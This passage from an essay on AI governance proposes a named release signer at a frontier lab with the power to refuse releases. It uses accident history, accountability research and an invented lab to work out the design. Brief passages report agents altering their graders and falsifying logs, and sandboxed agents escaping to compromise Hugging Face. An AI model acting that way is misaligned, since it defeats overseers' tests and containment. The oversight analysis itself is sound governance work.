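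Finally, the organisation can rewrite the rule. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. Outsiders can spot this fairly easily if the company publishes its changes, because they only have to compare two dates. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes a log of them. It has also said that it will "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its safety roadmap, a published plan for better protections, simply because it cannot meet them. But none of these measures imposes a waiting period, so a new policy can take effect on the day the public first sees it.

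### Leaving the signer without evidence

Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a cold launch would fail, though they had almost no data on cold launches. The warning sign in a meeting is that people treat missing test results as a reason to go ahead. The British rule that flying risks must be "demonstrably" acceptable puts the burden of proof on those who want to fly, but someone writing a summary can assert that the risks have been shown to be acceptable, as happened with Ajax.

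Bad news also tends to get milder on its way up, as it did between Ajax's crews and the minister. Two warning signs are reports that become more reassuring at each level and staff taking their complaints to social media. Confidential reporting channels are the usual remedy, but staff have to trust them and somebody has to analyse the reports. Britain's military aviation regulator did not have time to do that analysis properly.

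Making people more accountable can even increase the filtering. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about the text of an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An engineer whose manager wants to launch is similarly tempted to emphasise information that favours launching.

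A signer may accept someone else's assurance without checking it, as QinetiQ did on the Nimrod and Abarca did at TSB. Such a signer typically cannot say which tests are unfinished, and the signed statement may describe work that people still expect to complete. Abarca's fine gives other managers a reason to ask questions, but it came years after the migration and did not establish how much checking is enough.

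The holder may also lack the money or staff to check anything. *Columbia*'s safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for funding and analysis, so they were in no position to contradict it. Safety officers who have to borrow analysts from the project they are reviewing should expect the same difficulty. NASA now funds its technical authorities from outside the programmes, but they still lacked the data they needed on Boeing's Starliner.

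The Military Aviation Authority tried reducing duty holders' accountability. Its *Notification of Authorized Amendment* (2015) made them more accountable for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance, because they had no authority over the standards of that work. This was fairer to them, but someone still had to answer for the maintenance. The current regulation lists continuing airworthiness and maintenance among their responsibilities, but limits them to oversight where an accredited organisation does the maintenance.

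AI labs could run into this problem too. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. Little may have changed if the same people still do the work with as much time for it, but if they now do it alongside product work, OpenAI's leadership will be accepting risks on weaker evidence. Anthropic's policy makes the RSO responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", which is a useful power if the RSO can move staff and computers.

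### Authority for everyone and blame for a few

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work, but nobody used it to stop the crew removing the drilling mud. When a company says that anyone can stop a job, a useful check is when somebody last did. British banks had a similar problem because committees and overlapping reporting lines obscured who was responsible, as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn explained. Naming one person with ultimate authority, as US offshore rules now require, settles who is in charge but does not improve that person's judgement.

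After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, prosecutors charged the two well site leaders with manslaughter, but nobody more senior at BP. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a related danger, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

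One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly. American news reports focused on their mistakes. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automation, so they had little practice flying without it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

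A signer could end up in the same position. Suppose a lab's rules treat the process as sound once the safety officer has received the test results and had two days to object. If the results run to 900 pages and the model later causes harm, everyone else will have followed the procedure, even if the officer couldn't read all the results in time.

Some accidents produce no scapegoat. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the public mostly blamed the machine. Elish points out that the operators could not have known it had malfunctioned, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. By contrast, within days of a self-driving Uber killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the safety driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators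 reported two months later that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian.

There is therefore good reason for suspicion when someone is named in the news before investigators have reported. Aviation duty holders have some protection, because the rules call for a record of who overruled their objections to a budget decision. But such records help mainly in court or at an inquiry, and by then the signer may have lost their job. They also don't help a signer who didn't object because nobody told them about the danger.

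Elish was writing about operators of automated machines, who usually have seconds to act. A signer has more time and has agreed to take responsibility, so may deserve some blame. That depends on whether the signer had a real chance to find out about the danger and stop it.

### What a self-interested signer would do

Suppose a signer cares only about money. The signer will refuse only if

p × t × L > C

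where p is the chance that signing leads to serious harm, t is the chance that investigators trace the harm to the signer, L is the signer's personal loss if they do, and C is the personal cost of refusing.

For illustration, imagine a safety officer at an AI lab who would lose $5 million in shares if refusing led to dismissal, which the officer considers certain. The chance of serious harm is 1%, the chance that investigators trace it is 50%, and the penalty is $10 million. The expected penalty for signing is:

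0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $50,000

Refusing would cost a hundred times as much, so the officer signs. In fact, this officer would sign even if harm were 99% likely. Dividing C by t × L gives the chance of harm above which the officer refuses. With t and L unchanged, it falls in step with the cost of refusing:

| Personal cost of refusing | Officer refuses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
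| $5 million | 100%, so never |
| $500,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 1% |
| $5,000 | 0.1% |

In the formula, making the penalty ten times larger has the same effect as making the cost of refusing, C, ten times smaller. In practice, penalties reach their limit much sooner. If C stayed the same, the penalty would have to rise to $1 billion to make the officer refuse at a 1% risk, and hardly anyone could pay that. Perfect records would raise t from 50% to 100%, which would only double the expected penalty. The employer, however, controls most of what makes up C, including the officer's pay, shares and next job.

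Real penalties can be small relative to income. Abarca was fined £81,620, and his annual income was about £777,000. If opposing the migration had carried a one-in-ten chance of costing him a year's income, the expected cost would have been £77,700. A purely self-interested manager would have needed to be about 95% sure of being fined before refusing made financial sense. This calculation leaves out the damage to Abarca's career, which may well have cost him more than the fine.

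The bottom of the table shows the opposite problem. An officer who loses almost nothing by refusing will hold back a model over a one-in-a-thousand risk, even if the model would do a great deal of good. The formula doesn't include those benefits because they mostly go to other people. An override can correct for this, as long as the person who uses it has to accept the risk by name.

The model also leaves out conscience and reputation, so someone like McDonald may refuse even when signing is the better choice under the formula. The value of p is only the signer's own estimate, and a signer can keep it low by avoiding the test results. For the worst disasters, L could be close to zero, because there might be no court or company left to impose a penalty.

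### What research says about accountability

Studies of managers suggest that much of the harm a person risks by refusing is social. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which managers protect themselves by choosing an option they know is worse for the organisation. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive, and only 20% reported none.

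Of the managers who gave a relevant example, 35% described avoiding a conflict and 19% described giving in to pressure from superiors. One had hired a weaker internal candidate because the bosses wanted that person. Few managers mentioned legal consequences as an important reason. For a safety signer, the defensive choice may therefore be to sign, because refusing starts an argument immediately, while any prosecution would come years later. Artinger and colleagues also note that defensive decisions can increase risk, as when an investor buys an overpriced asset because everyone else is buying it.

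Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for causes rather than someone to blame. The survey could not establish which led to which, since defensive managers might also create teams that look for someone to blame. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Coping with uncertainty*, a later experiment in which 315 managers responded to hypothetical situations. The managers made more defensive decisions when there was neither a leader who seemed authentic nor a team in which people could safely admit problems. Either one was enough to offset the lack of the other. However, the managers' careers did not depend on these decisions.

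Heavy penalties can push people towards doing nothing. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, examine public officials who avoid useful decisions because they fear personal losses. A lab that threatened its safety officer with ruin might make the officer avoid useful decisions too, or might attract only reckless applicants.

Auditing lets researchers study the effect of a signature, because regulators in Britain and the United States named individual auditors in different ways. Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change, and British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In the first year, companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which express reservations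 about the accounts, and charged higher fees.

Auditors issued qualified reports more often once they had to sign their own names. This is particularly relevant to a right to refuse, because an auditor who issues a qualified report is declining to give a company the clean approval it wants.

The American rule was weaker. From 2017, US audit firms had to name the partner in a separate form, which they could file up to 35 days after the report first appeared in an official filing. The report itself still carried only the firm's signature. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year. But Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used comparison groups to separate the rule's effect from other trends, and found no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures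 of quality. Their design is more convincing than a comparison with the previous year, although it could have missed a small improvement.

Personally signing a report may affect people more than being named in a form that somebody files later. That would fit both sets of results. Alternatively, naming American auditors may have added little because they already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than auditors in other countries.

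Australia's rules on bank executives provide evidence from a setting closer to a safety role. From 2018, banks there had to assign specific responsibilities to named executives and directors. Canestrari-Soh (2021), in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, reported on interviews with 41 bankers at 15 banks. The bankers described more careful decisions and less groupthink in committees, and said that senior managers consulted risk staff more often. Their main complaint was paperwork. The regulator had not yet brought an enforcement case under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone being punished under them. But the heads of Westpac, a large bank, had recently lost their jobs over a money-laundering scandal, which frightened executives elsewhere. Canestrari-Soh thought the effect might fade as memory of the scandal faded.

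Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023) added survey evidence and again concluded that the rules made executives feel more accountable. In Britain, a survey of 60 senior managers for the trade body UK Finance also found more caution about risk, but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Both studies relied mainly on what bankers said about themselves.

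An organisation also has to choose whether to judge signers by their results or by how they reached the decision. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed laboratory experiments on this choice. People who expected to explain their reasoning usually searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. People who expected to be judged only on results did better on some tasks that called for a holistic impression rather than step-by-step analysis.

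These findings may not carry over to a real company. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their judges considered a good procedure, so they had to think broadly to defend themselves. A bank or a lab usually has an approved procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that people may simply follow it, even if it is inadequate, because they can defend having done so. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong in much this way.

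Holding people accountable for both their methods and their results may work better than either alone. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* tested this on people forecasting uncertain events. Judging forecasters on both made them more accurate than judging only their methods, and better at sharing knowledge than judging only their results. Unlike forecasters, who eventually find out whether they were right, a safety officer who stops a release may never learn whether the model would have hurt anyone. The organisation would therefore have to judge most refusals by the reasons for them.

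## How a right to refuse could work inside a frontier AI lab

A frontier lab could rewrite its own rules to give one person the power to refuse a model release. Making that power useful would be harder, because the person signing for a frontier model would have much less evidence than a Qualified Person, who compares tablets with a specification, or a station commander, who can ask engineers how often a rotor part cracks.

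### Judging a risk without an agreed limit

A signer needs to know how much risk is too much, but labs have mostly not defined this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

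*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a usable limit: at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A lab would then turn this limit into paired thresholds. For instance, if a model reaches a certain score on hacking tests, its safeguards must reach a certain score too.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet rigorously show that such thresholds keep the real risk under the limit. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the testers can be 95% confident only that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. If people sent ten million a year, up to 10,000 could succeed, even if real attackers were no more inventive than the testers.

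A signer could instead ask whether a model is more dangerous than the one before it, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. That question is easier to answer, but small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases were 10% riskier than its predecessor, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as risky as the model the lab started with.

The signer also has to judge different risks together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that labs mostly accept risks one at a time and seldom explain how they judge the total. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model.

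A signer at a lab could judge whether the tests are finished, whether the safeguards meet limits the lab set beforehand, and whether the argument for release makes sense, but could not honestly certify that the total risk is tolerable.

### What a safety case can offer

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments a lab can use in a safety case: the model is unable to cause the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. Once a model can break into a web browser, as GPT-6 Astra did, the lab has to rely on safeguards or the model's tendencies. Evidence about tendencies is hard to trust because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

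Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems, and they are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. The Nimrod's safety case created a false sense of safety even about a danger its analysts had listed. A signer could reduce this problem by having a second team write the case against release.

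### A public that cannot consent

NASA asks astronauts or their representatives to consent to the risk of a flight. A lab cannot do the same, because if its model helped someone make a biological weapon, the weapon could kill people who had never used the model. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through a democratic process. Until regulators do, companies should publish their own limits and consult the public. The signer would then apply a limit that other people had at least been able to criticise.

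Experts expect governments to take on much of this work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them about who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, but also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies median scores of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most kinds of risk.

Accepting a deployment adds a risk for people who had no say in it, while refusing mostly leaves the public with the risks it already has. This is a reason to make refusing easier than accepting. But a refusal can keep a medical or security tool from people who need it.

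### Which decisions need a signature

A lab makes many important choices before it asks anyone to sign off on a public release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording earlier decisions too, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. The proposal would let an independent supervisor stop a shorter list of actions: very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. Weakening safeguards also belongs on that list, because it can make an approved model more dangerous without a new release.

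| Decision | What the lab could undo |
|---|---|
| Using a model inside the company | Access, but not damage to outside systems or to later models it helped to train |
| Giving it to selected customers | Access, and the lab knows whom to warn |
| Releasing it to everyone through the lab's own computers | Access, but not what people have already done with it |
| Weakening a safeguard | The change, once somebody notices the problem |
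| Publishing the model for download | Almost nothing |

Even withdrawing access can be crude. The US government had barred only foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but the company withdrew them from everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort its users by nationality (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). It restored access in stages, after training a filter against the weakness that had worried officials.

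Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. The true share may be lower, because people are less likely to report an incident that somebody stopped early. For AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop them. A signer should therefore ask the lab to rehearse withdrawing the model before release and to write down when it could return.

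The signer's authority should not extend to everything customers do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a developer has the strongest claim to decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, and a weaker claim over how a particular business uses it. For example, the signer might forbid customers from running an agent unsupervised, but a hospital should decide whether to follow the agent's advice about a patient.

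### Independence and evidence produced by AI

The outsiders who review Anthropic's Risk Reports, and everyone above them in their organisation, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic does not require its Responsible Scaling Officer to meet this standard of independence, and a co-founder with shares could not meet it.

Any employee who signs off on releases has a financial interest in the lab, because it pays their salary. But the lab could make the signer more independent by choosing someone who isn't a founder, paying them in cash and letting only the board dismiss them. Owning shares could discourage the signer from refusing a release, because a refusal could lower the share price the same week. Shares would also give the signer a reason to prevent a disaster that could make them worthless, but such a disaster might never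 happen.

The signer also has to trust the evidence, and AI systems increasingly help produce it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in internal tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026 altered the program grading them and falsified their own activity logs. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, developers carefully consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

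A separate system should record what an agent does, and people should repeat a sample of the tests themselves. Another company's model could check far more of the work than people could, but it might have the same blind spots as the agent. If the signer needs AI to summarise thousands of pages, they should use a different model from the one under review.

### When rivals go ahead

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because one lab's pause might not make the world safer. Whether a refusal helps depends on the kind of danger. Suppose four labs are about to release similar models, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through its own behaviour. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

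1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

If one lab refuses to release its model, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

The refusal removes almost a quarter of the risk. It would backfire only if it made the other labs so much more careless that the risk from each of their models rose above about 1.3%. That could happen if the careful lab lost its influence and its ability to do safety research, as Anthropic fears.

A refusal by one lab may, however, do very little to prevent deliberate misuse if the other three models are available, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help. The signer should ask which kind of danger is at issue before accepting the argument that rivals will go ahead anyway.

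A refusal can also influence people outside the lab. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund agree that competition is a real problem, but argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have pushed others to act.

### Who should hold the power

Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a named person to a committee, because someone can later ask that person why they made the decision. They also want evidence that the power to stop works, either from real use or from a test watched by outsiders. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in labs adopting this kind of review. Their argument for naming someone is still sound, but one person cannot be an expert on biology, hacking and sabotage. A lab could also overcome a refusal by winning over or replacing just that person.

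Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes dividing risk management across a company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a model common in banking, in which managers are responsible for the risks they create, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the system works. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could uncover ineffective practices and take reports from whistleblowers. But audits slow people down, and senior managers can gain influence over the auditors.

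In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors could examine release approvals and the controls on overrides. These procedures change more slowly than models do, so findings about them would stay useful for longer. Auditors could discover that a chief executive had bypassed the signer, but they could not stop the release themselves.

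Campos and colleagues propose making a senior manager responsible for each major risk and having a chief risk officer challenge those managers. The manager responsible for cyberattack risk could become an expert in it and start work before training begins, but someone would still have to judge the model as a whole. The chief risk officer should not make the risk decisions, because nobody can properly challenge their own decision, and this is a good objection to having one safety officer do everything. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was mainly a decision-maker or an adviser.

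A board committee can overrule the chief executive, which an employee usually can't. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a single national project. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve decisions that might be irreversible. Any worried member of staff could trigger a short pause, while longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would give up relatively little by requiring board approval above a certain level of capability. But directors depend on what managers tell them, as TSB's did.

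An outside licensor could bind rival labs and would have a better claim to act for the public. Anthropic says third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But a licensor needs expertise and the willingness to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

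Surveyed experts agree more about checking models than about how to organise the checks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment and have third parties audit their models, but 25.5% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the company-wide system that a chief risk officer usually runs. They ran the survey in April and May 2023, before any lab had published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues examined labs' frameworks in 2025 and found a median score of 0% for having an executive risk officer.

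A lab could combine most of these proposals. One person would sign off on releases, a separate risk officer would challenge the signer, auditors would check the process, and a board committee would oversee them all.

### Appointing the signer

In an invented case, a lab called Ashdown has built Tern, an AI agent that can operate a customer's computers for days at a time. The board appoints Lindqvist as signer for three years. The appointment letter provides that:

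- nobody may deploy a model, inside or outside the company, or weaken a safeguard, without Lindqvist's signature;
- a named deputy may sign when Lindqvist is away, but not for anything Lindqvist has refused;
- Lindqvist reports to the board's safety committee and has no sales or product targets;
- Lindqvist has six analysts and a separate computing budget;
- only the board can dismiss Lindqvist, and it must give its reasons to an outside body.

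Lindqvist has spent ten years testing AI systems, is not a founder and has sold all shares in AI companies. The outside body checks these qualifications and endorses the appointment, as the Military Aviation Authority does for duty holders. Labs would have to create such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs pay for independent supervision through a common fund, so that no lab pays its own supervisors.

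### Four answers to one release

Ashdown's staff give Lindqvist a 25-page safety case and access to all the evidence behind it. The first page lists unfinished tests, unexplained results and staff objections in the objectors' own words. It also identifies any AI-generated evidence. A second team supplies the case against release, and the risk officer adds comments.

Lindqvist has ten working days to answer once the file is complete. If Lindqvist misses the deadline, Tern stays where it is, and a software lock prevents anyone from releasing it. Nobody needs a signature to strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model.

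Months earlier, Ashdown decided that its monitoring system must catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. The system caught 480 of 500 (96%) in short tasks, but only 110 of 200 (55%) in tasks lasting days. Price, the chief executive, makes four requests.

| Price's request | Lindqvist's answer | Reason or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff use Tern for short tasks | Accept | Monitoring meets the 90% limit |
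| Give it to 300 customers | Accept within limits | Tasks of two hours at most, no access to payment systems, and a new decision after 60 days |
| Release it to everyone for tasks lasting days | Refuse | Monitoring misses 45% of sabotage attempts |
| Remove a biology filter for research hospitals | Cannot judge | An AI system graded the tests and nobody has checked its work |

An answer of "cannot judge" stops the change just as a refusal does, but Lindqvist doesn't have to claim that removing the filter is dangerous. Staff then know to check the grades. This answer would have suited Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch.

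### Overriding a refusal

Price expects a rival to release a similar agent within a week and wants to offer long tasks immediately. Under Ashdown's rules, Price can override the refusal by signing a statement that explains why the risk is acceptable and how long the override will last. As under MOD's rules for duty holders, the override does not oblige Lindqvist to accept the risk.

The board's safety committee and the outside body receive both sets of reasons three working days before the release. The committee can cancel the override. If it doesn't, Price becomes the named owner of the risk. Price could not use this procedure to publish Tern for download, because the lab could never take it back. Publishing it that way would need Lindqvist's signature or the votes of three-quarters of the committee.

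Ashdown publishes a summary of each decision and names anyone who overrides a refusal. The names of junior staff who objected go only to the outside body, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, so that these employees don't suffer for speaking up.

A determined chief executive with a compliant board could still release the model. To prevent that, Ashdown would have to give the outside body its own power to stop a release, either by contract or because the law required it. A contract might be hard to enforce, since a lab facing an expensive stop could try to withdraw from it.

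Lindqvist also needs protection after refusing. Ashdown pays Lindqvist a fixed cash salary with no bonus for releases. If the board removes Lindqvist within two years of a refusal, it must pay the rest of the three-year salary plus another year's pay, unless the outside body finds serious misconduct. Signing without examining the evidence counts as misconduct. If an approved model later causes harm, reviewers ask whether Lindqvist took the warnings seriously and had good reasons for the decision, because a careful decision can still turn out badly.

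### Three earlier failures

This design would probably have delayed the *Challenger* launch. The first page of the file would have shown that the forecast temperature was far below that of any previous flight, and an answer of "cannot judge" would have been enough to stop the countdown. After McDonald refused, Kilminster could not have signed in his place. A senior official could still have overridden the refusal, but only after reading the engineers' reasons.

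The flattering version of GPT-4o is a harder case. Lindqvist would have read the testers' vague complaint alongside good results from tests and a user trial. A cautious signer might have accepted a limited release for a few weeks. That could have exposed the problem, or users might have enjoyed the flattery, as they seem to have in OpenAI's trial.

The design would probably have missed the start of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Lindqvist might well have approved the tests on the understanding that the agents could not escape their sealed environment. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

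A signed limit might have helped in May. If Lindqvist's approval had ended automatically at the first unexplained connection to the internet, the tests would have stopped until someone investigated. But the limit would have worked only if the engineers reported the traffic, and they might have dismissed it as a minor fault.

### What it would cost

Gomez and colleagues put the typical gap between major model releases at about 110 days. A review of ten working days takes two calendar weeks, or 13% of that gap. If Lindqvist handled Price's four requests one after another, the reviews would take up about half the gap. The office would have to work on several decisions at once and start before training was finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs publish how long each model took to build and to check. If checking keeps falling behind, the lab may be starting its next model before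 it understands the last one.

A signer can also be too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Counting refusals would not reveal this. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more useful to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Ashdown could also require Lindqvist to state, with every refusal, what evidence would change the answer.

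It would be hard to recruit people like Lindqvist. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked at a lab, and many own shares that could be worth far more than a signer's salary. Signers would also be blamed if something went wrong, but would get little credit otherwise. A lab might have to choose between an expert with friends throughout the company and an outsider who needs a year to learn how its models work.

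The most dangerous drawback may be that customers and politicians take a signature as proof of safety when the signer had only found no good reason to refuse. Staff might also look less hard for dangerous abilities if finding them made a refusal likely. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic identified a similar problem with its old policy, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold triggered expensive safeguards.

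Ashdown's auditors could test the signer as well as the models. Once a year they might remove an important test result from a practice file and see whether Lindqvist noticed. If Lindqvist signed, the board would learn, before a real model was at stake, that the office needed more staff, more time or a different signer.
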